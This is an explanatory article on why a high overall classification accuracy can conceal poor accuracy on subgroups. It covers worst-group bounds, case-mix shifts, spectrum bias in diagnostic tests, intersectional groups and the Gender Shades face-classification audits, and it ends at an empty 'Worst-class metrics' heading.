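# Overall accuracy and worst-case accuracy: how a good average can hide failure on part of the data

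## What overall accuracy leaves out

A classifier assigns each case it receives to one of a set of classes. A diagnostic classifier, for example, might sort scans into those that show a disease and those that do not. Overall accuracy is the share of all test cases that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is one minus that share. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, describe accuracy as by far the most widespread single measure of performance, probably because it is so easy to understand. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even when the classifier fails on part of the data, such as scans from one kind of patient. Where errors have serious consequences, an evaluator therefore needs a worst-case figure as well as the average.

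### Training data, test data and cross-validation

Most classifiers are built with machine learning. A learning method fits a model to cases with known labels, called the training data. The model can do very well on these cases and badly on new ones, so evaluators hold back other labelled cases, called the test set, and count the model's mistakes on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

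When labelled cases are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for the model to learn from. The usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. The evaluator divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been used once for testing. The reported accuracy is the average over the k tests. With 1,000 cases and ten folds, the evaluator trains each of the ten models on 900 cases and tests it on the other 100.

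In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) gives reasons to read the resulting number with care. The training sets overlap heavily, so the ten tests are not independent. And because each model trains on only part of the data, its training set may contain very few examples of a rare kind of case, or none.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose that every test case belongs to exactly one of m groups. A group is any part of the data that one can describe without knowing which cases the classifier got wrong, such as "women over 60", and its share is the fraction of all cases that belong to it. If a group has share s and the classifier's accuracy within it is a, then correct answers from that group make up s × a of the whole test set. Adding up the groups gives overall accuracy:

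A = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 scans, 900 of a common type and 100 of a rare type. It classifies 98% of the common scans correctly, but only 60% of the rare ones. That makes 882 plus 60 correct classifications, or 942 out of 1,000, so its overall accuracy is 94.2%.

The rare type makes up a tenth of the scans but accounts for 40 of the 58 mistakes, more than two thirds. A classifier that read both types at 94.2% would have the same overall accuracy, and a hospital that saw only that figure could not tell the two classifiers apart. Accuracy on the rare type could even fall below 60% without changing the overall figure, if accuracy on the common type rose slightly. Overall accuracy can also make a bad change look good, because the common type carries nine tenths of the weight. A change that gains one percentage point on the common type and loses eight on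 the rare type raises overall accuracy by a tenth of a point.

A population's case mix is the share of each group in it, and the test data may have a different case mix from the place where the classifier is used. In a specialist clinic where half the scans are of the rare type, the same classifier would score 79%, with its accuracy on each type unchanged. In a clinic that saw only the rare type, it would score 60%. No mix of the two types can give a lower score, because a weighted average never falls below its smallest term. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, describe accuracy on the worst group as performance under the extreme case mix that consists of that group alone. This lower limit is guaranteed only if cases within each group stay the same from one place to the next, which Jo and colleagues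 doubt for small groups, whose few examples may represent them poorly.

The formula also requires groups that do not overlap. "Women" and "people over 60" overlap, so a 70-year-old woman would be counted twice, and the shares could add up to more than one. Dividing the data into the four combinations of sex and age band avoids this.

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. A test set with the same proportions would have had too few of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. So they gave each kind of bird equal numbers of both backgrounds in the test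 set, then computed average accuracy by weighting each of the four combinations of bird and background by its share of the training data. A standard image network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, so the gap appeared only on the test set.

### Why accuracy differs between subsets

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the error on each group into bias, variance and noise. Bias is how far the model's typical prediction is from the best possible one. Variance is how much its predictions change with different training data. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the same inputs. More training data reduces variance but not noise, so an evaluator who finds a group with low accuracy has reason to check which of the three is causing the errors.

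Often the group a model fails on has few training examples. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* studied models that flag abnormal medical images and found that performance on a patient group rose almost linearly with the group's share of the training data. The correlations were about 0.98 in the experiments on sex and 0.97 for age, but a weaker 0.68 for race. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* reports a more direct test. The researchers added training cases from one weak subgroup, patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, and held the rest of the training data fixed. With 2,000 such cases, the model ranked patients in this subgroup by risk about as well as it did in many of the other subgroups.

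A model can also do badly on a group because it relies on a misleading cue, which fits most cases but has nothing to do with the task. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gives the standard example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. It does well on average but fails on cows standing on sand. Waterbirds was deliberately built to have this problem, but such cues also arise by accident. Sagawa and colleagues cite a dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowd workers who wrote the examples tended to use words such as "never" in the contradictions, so a model can score well by looking for those words but will often make mistakes on contradictions without them. Collecting more data in the same way would only add more examples with the same cue.

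Some classes are harder to separate in one group than in another. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, discuss a study of chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some diseases, including pleural thickening and pneumothorax. A shortage of female training data cannot explain that result. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the cause might be breast tissue, which obscures part of the chest in frontal X-rays. Cases that are hard to separate need not belong to any one group. Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, concentrate on the class-overlap area, where cases of different classes lie close together. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that when the unavoidable error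 differs between two groups, no model can be expected to have equal error rates on both unless it gets additional information or moves further from the best achievable predictions.

Wrong labels corrupt the test data as well as the training data. If a tenth of a group's labels are wrong at random in a two-class task, a classifier that is actually right 95% of the time will agree with the recorded label in only 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so its accuracy on that group will look lower than it is. Petersen and colleagues report that label noise in standard chest X-ray datasets is highest for the oldest patients, so part of any measured gap between age groups may be an artefact. Systematic errors can instead make accuracy look higher than it is. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in women, a model trained on their diagnoses will learn to do the same, and a test set with the same bias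 will count its misses as correct answers.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that the Waterbirds benchmark also contains mislabelled images. A worst-group figure such as the 60.0% above may therefore reflect labelling errors as well as the model's mistakes.

### The accuracy paradox

An older and better-known complaint about accuracy, called the accuracy paradox, concerns classes rather than groups. When one class is much more common than the others, a classifier that always predicts that class will have high accuracy but be useless.

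The textbook example is from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the country. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 called for a tornado, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. The full table appears in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather-research body:

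| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Precision and recall reveal this failure. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, here 28 out of 100. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, here 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%. The forecaster who never predicts a tornado has a recall of zero. But neither measure shows whether a classifier does poorly on a particular group within a class, so reporting both does not fix the weakness of accuracy in general, as evaluators sometimes assume it does.

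Suppose that half of the 1,000 scans show the disease, with the same proportion in each type, and that the classifier is equally accurate on diseased and healthy scans. Among the 900 common scans, it finds 441 of 450 diseased cases and raises 9 false alarms. Among the 100 rare ones, it finds 30 of 50 and raises 20 false alarms. In total, it finds 471 of 500 diseased cases and makes 500 positive predictions, of which 471 are correct. Precision and recall are therefore both 94.2%, the same as overall accuracy. The classes are balanced, so the accuracy paradox does not arise, but the classifier still misses 40% of diseased cases in the rare type, which becomes visible only when recall is computed separately for each type.

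*Change is Hard* (2023) makes the same distinction when it classifies the ways training and test populations differ. It separates class imbalance from attribute imbalance (in scan type, for example) and from misleading cues. These problems can occur together, and a class can itself count as a group. *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* argues for worst-case figures alongside accuracy because a generally accurate image classifier may do unexpectedly badly on particular classes.

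### What "worst case" means

In security research, worst-case accuracy usually means accuracy against an adversary who deliberately alters the inputs, for instance by changing an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. This differs from accuracy on the worst-performing group, since a classifier might do equally well on every group of ordinary scans and still fail on doctored ones. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports both average and worst-class accuracy, separately for unaltered and altered images. Accuracy is much lower on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average error on altered images is almost one half, even for models trained on such images.

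For data that nobody has tampered with, "worst case" has three meanings. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a stated list of groups. Worst accuracy at a minimum share is the lowest average accuracy of any subpopulation that is defined by chosen attributes and makes up at least a stated fraction of the data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates it without a list of groups. The hardest split is the division into training and test data on which a learning method scores lowest. *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates* (2021) points out that k folds cover only a small fraction of the possible splits, so ordinary cross-validation is unlikely to include the hardest one.

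A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on the others. Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups are listed, and the list may omit the groups that matter most. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found larger gaps among subgroups identified by an automatic search than among those defined by the recorded patient data. Setting a minimum share removes the need for a list, but a larger subpopulation's average can still hide poor accuracy in a group below that share. Both of these measures describe one trained classifier, whereas the hardest split describes a learning method, because each new split requires training a new model.

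## How low accuracy on a subset can fall when overall accuracy is high

Overall accuracy puts some limit on how badly a classifier can do on part of the data, because it fixes the total number of mistakes. A classifier that is 95% accurate on 1,000 test cases makes 50 mistakes. It must therefore be at least 75% accurate on any subset of 200 cases, but its accuracy on a subset of 50 could be 0%.

### The lower bound

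Let e be the error rate over n test cases, and let p be the share of some subset. The classifier makes e × n mistakes, and the subset has p × n cases. The number of mistakes inside the subset cannot be larger than either of these numbers, so the subset's error rate is at most e/p, and never more than 1. Its accuracy is therefore at least

max(0, 1 − e/p)

A classifier scores this low when all its mistakes fall inside the subset or, if the subset is too small to hold them all, when it gets every case in the subset wrong. So if we know only the overall accuracy and the subset's share of the data, we can't guarantee a higher accuracy on the subset. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves the same formula for the error rate on the worst part of a dataset, and gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate overall and always wrong on the worst tenth.

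| Share of the subset | Lowest possible accuracy at 95% overall | Lowest possible accuracy at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |

A classifier with 99% overall accuracy on 10,000 patients could be wrong about every member of a group of 100. Accuracy is guaranteed to be at least *a* on every subset that makes up a share *p* of the data only if the overall error rate is at most *p* × (1 − *a*). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy on every subset containing 5% of the data therefore requires 99.5% overall accuracy, and for subsets containing 1% it requires 99.9%. When overall accuracy is lower than this, an evaluator has to measure accuracy on a small group separately to know how well the classifier does on it. The same arithmetic applies to cross-validation, where ten folds can average 95% even if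 accuracy on one of them is only 50%.

Accuracy on real groups is usually higher than the bound. In the example of the 1,000 scans, the error rate was 5.8% and the rare type made up a tenth of the cases, so accuracy on the rare type could have been as low as 42%, but it was 60%. Sagawa and colleagues tested how well a standard image network could tell blond hair from dark in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex was only 41.1%, which is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing. The smallest combination, blond men, made up less than 1% of the training images, and the bound for a group of that size is zero.

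### Why the worst of all subsets adds nothing

Any imperfect classifier has 0% accuracy on one subset, the examples it gets wrong, which make up a share e of the data. The lowest accuracy on any subset is therefore 0% whether the classifier is right 60% of the time or 99.9% of the time. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in one sample.

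Setting a minimum subset size does not by itself make worst-case accuracy more informative than overall accuracy. Suppose an evaluator considers every subset that contains at least a fifth of the data. The worst subset contains all the mistakes, plus enough correct answers to reach the minimum size, so its error rate is five times the overall error rate. A classifier with 95% overall accuracy scores 75% on this measure, and one with 94% scores 70%. These scores are lower than the overall accuracies, but they can never reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

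Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for a wider family of worst cases. They give each case a weight instead of choosing a subset, limit how unequal the weights can be, and find the weights that maximise the classifier's error rate. Of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst-case rates are 100%. Tuning a model's settings to minimise this worst-case error therefore leads to the same settings as minimising ordinary error. This is because the weights can single out each mistake and every mistake counts the same, so only the number of mistakes matters.

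Zhai and colleagues found an exception for classifiers that make random choices. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every case. A classifier that picks one of the five at random each time is also 90% accurate on average. But it has at least an 80% chance of being right on every case, so its expected accuracy on the worst tenth of cases is 80% rather than zero. The random choice spreads the same expected number of mistakes over more cases.

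An ordinary classifier's worst-case accuracy is informative only if the subsets are defined without reference to its mistakes. Hu and colleagues suggest that users group cases by what they know about them, such as the time and place of collection. The definitions must also be fairly coarse, because a list of 50 patient record numbers can pick out exactly the 50 patients the classifier got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups defined by simple rules about recorded attributes.

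Combining such descriptions with a minimum size keeps tiny groups from deciding the result. The worst accuracy at a minimum share does this. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) has a related aim, which is to train models to control the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size.

### When the case mix changes

In the scan example, overall accuracy falls from 94.2% to 82.8% if the rare type rises from 10% to 40% of cases (0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 60). Overall accuracy falls by 3.8 points for every ten-point increase in the rare type's share.

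Accuracy can fall no further than the 60% of the rare type, and the same kind of limit holds for any number of groups. Suppose that each case belongs to exactly one of m groups, with accuracies a₁ to aₘ, and call the lowest of them a_min. At a new place the groups have shares q₁ to qₘ, which are not negative and add up to one. Since no group's accuracy is below a_min, overall accuracy at the new place is

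q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₘaₘ ≥ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ) × a_min = a_min

The lowest overall accuracy that any mix of cases can produce is the worst-group accuracy, which occurs when every case belongs to the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues obtain the same result from linear programming, where a quantity that is linear in the groups' shares reaches its extreme when one group makes up the whole population.

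A hospital that cannot predict its future case mix can therefore treat worst-group accuracy as a lower bound on overall accuracy, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same and every new case belongs to one of the tested groups. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces a type of image outside those groups, accuracy on those images could be anything.

A population drawn entirely from the worst group may be very unlikely, and Hu and colleagues give a formula for more modest changes:

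worst error rate = overall error rate + √δ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the groups' error rates, weighted by their shares in the test data, and δ limits how far the case mix may move. The distance between two mixes is the average of (new share / old share − 1)² across groups, weighted by the old shares. The formula holds for this measure of distance, and only while δ is not too large.

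For the scans, σ is 11.4 percentage points. Changing the share of rare scans from 10% to 40% is a shift of distance 1 (0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 3²), so the worst error rate is 5.8 + 11.4 = 17.2%, which matches the accuracy of 82.8% found above. A classifier that scored 94.2% on both types would have a σ of zero, and changing their shares would not affect its overall accuracy.

Hu and colleagues tested how much changes in group shares matter on several standard datasets, treating each class as a group. On census records, an ordinarily trained model had an error rate of 15.3% with the original class shares and 30.4% with the worst shares they allowed. Training the model against changes in the shares lowered the worst-case error rate to 19.1%, but raised the error rate with the original shares to 18.7%.

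### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers have studied what happens when accuracy within a group does change. They usually describe a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, or recall, which is its accuracy on people with the disease, and its specificity, which is its accuracy on people without it. If both stayed the same everywhere, the test's accuracy on any mixture of sick and healthy people would be at least the lower of the two.

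Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, examined why many tests introduced with optimism had later proved worthless. They reviewed a series of studies and found that sensitivity and specificity could be falsely high if a study included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They also warned that results could look too good if the test was interpreted and the true diagnosis established without keeping the two independent.

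One of their examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that some cancers produce. According to Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, the first study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. When later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers and patients with other bowel disorders, the test's accuracy "plummeted". Doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only for monitoring patients already known to have the disease.

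This problem became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because the variation is a property of the tests. Many diseases lie on a continuum, with a cut-off that separates sick from healthy, and people close to the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify. A study that compares very ill patients with very healthy volunteers includes few people near the cut-off, so the test performs better in the study than it will in practice.

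Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. A family doctor who relied on the hospital figures, and knew that a tenth of patients with the symptoms had the infection, would put the chance of infection after a positive result at 78%, when it is actually 50%.

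A real test's accuracy can differ widely between groups of patients. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied a dipstick test for urinary infection in 366 adults. Before testing, doctors estimated each patient's chance of infection. The test's sensitivity was 92% in patients the doctors thought likely to be infected and 56% in the others, although the 56% estimate is very imprecise.

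Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, compared results of the cervical smear test in 1,320 women who came for routine screening and 461 whom doctors had referred after an abnormal smear. Sensitivity was 70% in screening and 93% in the referral clinics. Specificity, the share of healthy women the test classified correctly, was 94% in screening but only 60% in the referral clinics. An evaluator with only the screening data might have taken 70% as the lowest either measure could fall.

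Part of that gap arose because the people reading the smears knew the patients' histories. When pathologists reread the slides without this information and settled their disagreements, specificity at the referral clinics rose to 77%. This time it was above the lowest figure in screening, which was then 75%.

Patients with the disease include both mild and severe cases, and sensitivity is a weighted average over the two groups. A change in the proportion of mild cases can therefore lower sensitivity even if the test works as well as before on each group. In that case, dividing the patients by severity would restore the lower limit on accuracy. But an evaluator cannot assume that any particular division is fine enough. In the smear study, the clinic setting still affected the test's performance after Elie and Coste accounted for the women's age and whether they carried the virus that causes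 cervical cancer.

### Intersecting groups

A list of groups can also be too coarse because it considers one attribute at a time. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and that a classifier has these accuracies:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| Men | 70% | 98% | 84% |
| Both sexes | 84% | 84% | 84% |

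The classifier is wrong for three in ten older women and three in ten younger men, but an evaluator who compares only women with men and younger people with older people finds 84% accuracy in all four groups and may conclude that it works equally well for everyone. Accuracy can also fall below 84% if the mix of cases changes. It would be close to 70% at a clinic that mostly treated older women. The proof about case mixes does not rule this out, because it does not apply to groups that overlap. It does apply to the four cells of the table, whose lowest accuracy is 70%.

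Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example concerns positive decisions rather than correct ones. A classifier gives a positive result to all black men and all white women, and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each sex and half of each race receive a positive result, but no black women do. This pattern can arise unintentionally, and Kearns and colleagues found similar fairness violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

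The bound from the start of this section also limits how low accuracy can fall within a single-attribute group. Women in the table have an error rate of 16%, and older women are half of them, so accuracy on older women could be no lower than 68% (1 − 0.16/0.5). With a third yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the patient smokes, there are eight cells, and each is a quarter of any single-attribute group that contains it. Accuracy in a cell could then be as low as 36% while every single-attribute group still scored 84%. This would happen if two opposite cells, such as older women who smoke and younger men who do not, scored 36% and the other six scored 100%. Crossing only two of the attributes would give a lowest accuracy of 68%, which would show that there is a problem but understate its size.

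Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for such cells in systems that classify faces as male or female. They measured accuracy under single visual conditions, such as poor image quality, and then for combinations of these conditions with attributes such as race and age. These are their results for a standard image network on three collections of photographs:

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst single visual condition | Worst combination |
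|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 92.34% | 86.59% (bright lighting) | 65.91% |
| FairFace | 92.78% | 83.38% (low image quality) | 71.74% |
| CelebA | 98.94% | 89.31% (blur) | 91.43% |

On UTKFace, accuracy on the worst single condition was about six points below overall accuracy, and accuracy on the worst combination of conditions was more than 26 points below. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because combining attributes produces many small groups, and the lowest accuracy measured among them is likely to underestimate that group's true accuracy.

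The CelebA figures have a different problem, which is that the reported minimum of 91.43% is higher than the 89.31% accuracy on blurred images. Accuracy on blurred images is an average over all the combinations that include blur, so if it is correct, at least one of those combinations must score 89.31% or lower. The reported minimum must therefore leave some of them out. Aslam and colleagues set a minimum size for the groups they ranked, which may have excluded the weakest combinations, or they may not have crossed blur with the other attributes.

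Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 cells and twenty produce more than a million. Kearns and colleagues proved that detecting whether a classifier treats some subgroup unfairly is computationally hard in the worst case, even for subgroups defined by simple rules. They also showed that the task is equivalent to a standard learning problem, for which practical methods often work well, and used such methods to search for unfairly treated subgroups across 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends a simpler approach, which is to cross the two or three attributes that matter most to the decision, if the sample is large enough, and report the worst group alongside the average.

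## Choosing the groups to test

It is best to choose the groups for a worst-group accuracy report before looking at any results. An evaluator who starts from the mistakes can nearly always find a description that fits many of them, and a developer who already knows the scores can redraw an age band until a bad result disappears.

### Reasons to include a group

A group should be on the list if mistakes on it would do serious harm, even if the group is rare. For a classifier that reads scans, one such group might be scans that show a fast-growing cancer that doctors can treat only if they catch it early. Harm also depends on how often people use the system on a group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than other people to undergo face recognition searches. Yet the datasets that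 researchers used to test such systems contained few dark-skinned faces.

A group also matters if it is likely to be more common in use than in the test set. The rare scans in the earlier example were a tenth of the test set but could be half of the cases at a specialist clinic. The evaluator can look for such groups by comparing the test data with records from the places that plan to use the classifier.

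Other groups belong on the list because their cases are difficult for a known reason. The reason could be old equipment, poor lighting, a site that prepares samples in its own way, or a disease subtype with faint signs, and the people who collect the data often know about it. Buolamwini and Gebru chose to group faces by skin type partly because camera makers tune their default settings for lighter skin, so photographs of darker faces are more often badly exposed.

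Other groups to test come from laws that forbid discrimination by characteristics such as sex and race. But a legal category may be a poor guide to where a classifier fails. People who count as black in the United States vary widely in skin colour, and racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Buolamwini and Gebru also mention an earlier study that found no effect of ethnicity on gender classification, but it had divided faces only into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". An evaluator may need race labels to check for discrimination and skin type labels to look for a cause.

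### The cost of crossing attributes

Some failures appear only when two attributes are combined, as in the four-cell example of age and sex. Combining attributes divides the same test data into smaller cells. Suppose a hospital wants 100 scans in every cell, enough to measure an accuracy of 60% to within about ten points. Suppose also that 10% of scans are of the rare type, 20% come from an old scanner, half are from women and 10% are from patients over 80, and that these attributes are unrelated.

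| Attributes crossed | Cells | Share of smallest cell | Scans needed if taken at random | Scans needed if collected cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan type | 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Scan type, scanner | 4 | 2% | 5,000 | 400 |
| Scan type, scanner, sex | 8 | 1% | 10,000 | 800 |
| Scan type, scanner, sex, age | 16 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,600 |

Collecting scans separately for each cell takes far less work, provided the hospital can search its archive for each combination. The test set then no longer matches the hospital's real case mix, so the evaluator must weight each cell by its share of the hospital's actual cases when calculating overall accuracy.

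Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 22 of the 500 public figures in an existing US government dataset (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. At that rate, a dataset would need about 2,300 people to include 100 darker-skinned women. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their many women in parliament and their contrasting skin colours. The new dataset had about 270 darker-skinned women, and more people in each of the other three combinations of skin type and sex.

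Testing each attribute on its own takes little work, so the evaluator can report figures for every attribute on the list. Crossing attributes is worth the extra work when there is reason to think that a combination is harder than either attribute alone, as dark skin in dim light might be. If a cell is too small, the evaluator can merge neighbouring values instead of dropping the attribute. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six skin types of a standard medical scale into "lighter" and "darker", partly because a label assigned from a photograph could easily be off by one. However, if a classifier fails only on the darkest skin type, the merged figure will understate the problem. The results should show any cell that is still too small as untested, because readers will otherwise assume that the classifier did no worse there than on the listed groups.

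### Gender Shades and later audits

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru used their portraits to test commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The portraits were an easy test, since most people faced the camera in reasonable light. These were the error rates:

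| Service | Overall | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of each service's mistakes. Looking at gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% on all women and 12.9% on all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% on darker-skinned women. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on all darker-skinned people but made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men.

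The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African members, a group with more consistent portraits and both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The pattern remained, and every mistake Microsoft's service made in this subset was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the cause may still be face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that go along with skin colour and were rare in the training data, rather than skin colour itself.

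All three companies released new versions, and researchers repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates on darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. These results suggest that publishing the group figures pushed the named companies to improve them, though this was not a controlled experiment.

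IBM's own version of the test found an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the outside researchers found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the predictions its system made with more than 99% confidence. Leaving out the hard cases can make a group's accuracy look much better, so an evaluator should state what happened to every case in the group.

Later audits found that the improvement did not extend to every task or set of photographs. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on several face-analysis tasks, and found that with few exceptions all three did worst on darker-skinned people and on women. Clarifai's gender classifier, which had not been publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps than the other two. In *Two-Face* (2021), Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues reused a set of 1,600 celebrity photographs from an earlier audit. Accuracy on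 gender was slightly lower than before, and accuracy on age had dropped by more than 15% for both Microsoft and Amazon. An evaluator who relies on a published audit should therefore check which version of the software it covered, and repeat the test after an update.

In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Microsoft's service identified the correct gender in 98.22% of unaltered photographs. On pictures of cricketers from richer countries, the gap between groups ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++. These figures cannot be compared directly with those for the parliamentary portraits, but they are a reason not to assume that a gap that is small on one set of photographs will be small on another.

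### Adding lighting and image quality

The groups in these audits describe people, but the conditions in which someone takes a photograph can matter as much. Aslam and colleagues tested their image network on combinations of five attributes in the UTKFace photographs: race, age, lighting, image quality and facial accessories. Its accuracy was 92.34% overall and 65.91% on the worst combination. Five attributes with only three values each would produce 243 combinations.

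CelebA, one of the three collections Aslam and colleagues used, came with labels for features such as glasses and blur. For the other two, they estimated lighting from the brightness of the image and quality from its sharpness, then ranked the images in each collection and divided them into low, medium and high. Evaluators can use this method to test conditions that nobody recorded, but "low quality" only means low compared with the rest of that collection. An evaluator who expects much worse cameras in use should set a fixed cut-off instead. The brightness of a face photograph also depends on the person's skin, so a "low lighting" group may contain well-lit people with dark skin.

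Aslam and colleagues left out groups below a minimum size but do not state what it was. The accuracy scores give some idea of how small the remaining groups were. A score of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, and no group smaller than 44 can produce it. On the FairFace collection, the worst score of 71.74% matches 33 out of 46. In a group of 44, one image changes accuracy by 2.3 points.

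The five attributes did not include sex, because the network had to predict it. Each group's accuracy is therefore an average over men and women, which could hide a difference between them. All three services in the 2017 audit made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on darker-skinned men. Splitting each group by sex might have revealed still lower accuracies, but a group of 44 would have become two groups of about 22.

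A second type of network, a vision transformer, had only slightly higher overall accuracy on UTKFace, at 93.67%, but scored 74.19% on its worst group. On FairFace the two networks were almost equal on both measures. Aslam and colleagues also retrained the first network in several ways and retested it on the same groups. Giving more weight to images from rare groups raised its worst-group accuracy on UTKFace from 65.91% to 74.19%. A group of 44 images cannot produce a score of 74.19%, but 23 correct answers out of 31 can, so the lowest score after retraining probably belonged to a different group. The evaluator needs the scores of all the listed groups before and after retraining to see which improved.

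Another method, which trains the network to reduce errors on whichever group is doing worst, narrowed the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy the most, from 26.43 to 16.68 points. But the gap narrowed partly because overall accuracy fell to 89.41%, and worst-group accuracy rose only to 72.73%. Because the gap can shrink even when accuracy falls for every group, it is safer to compare the two accuracies themselves.

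### Worst-class metrics

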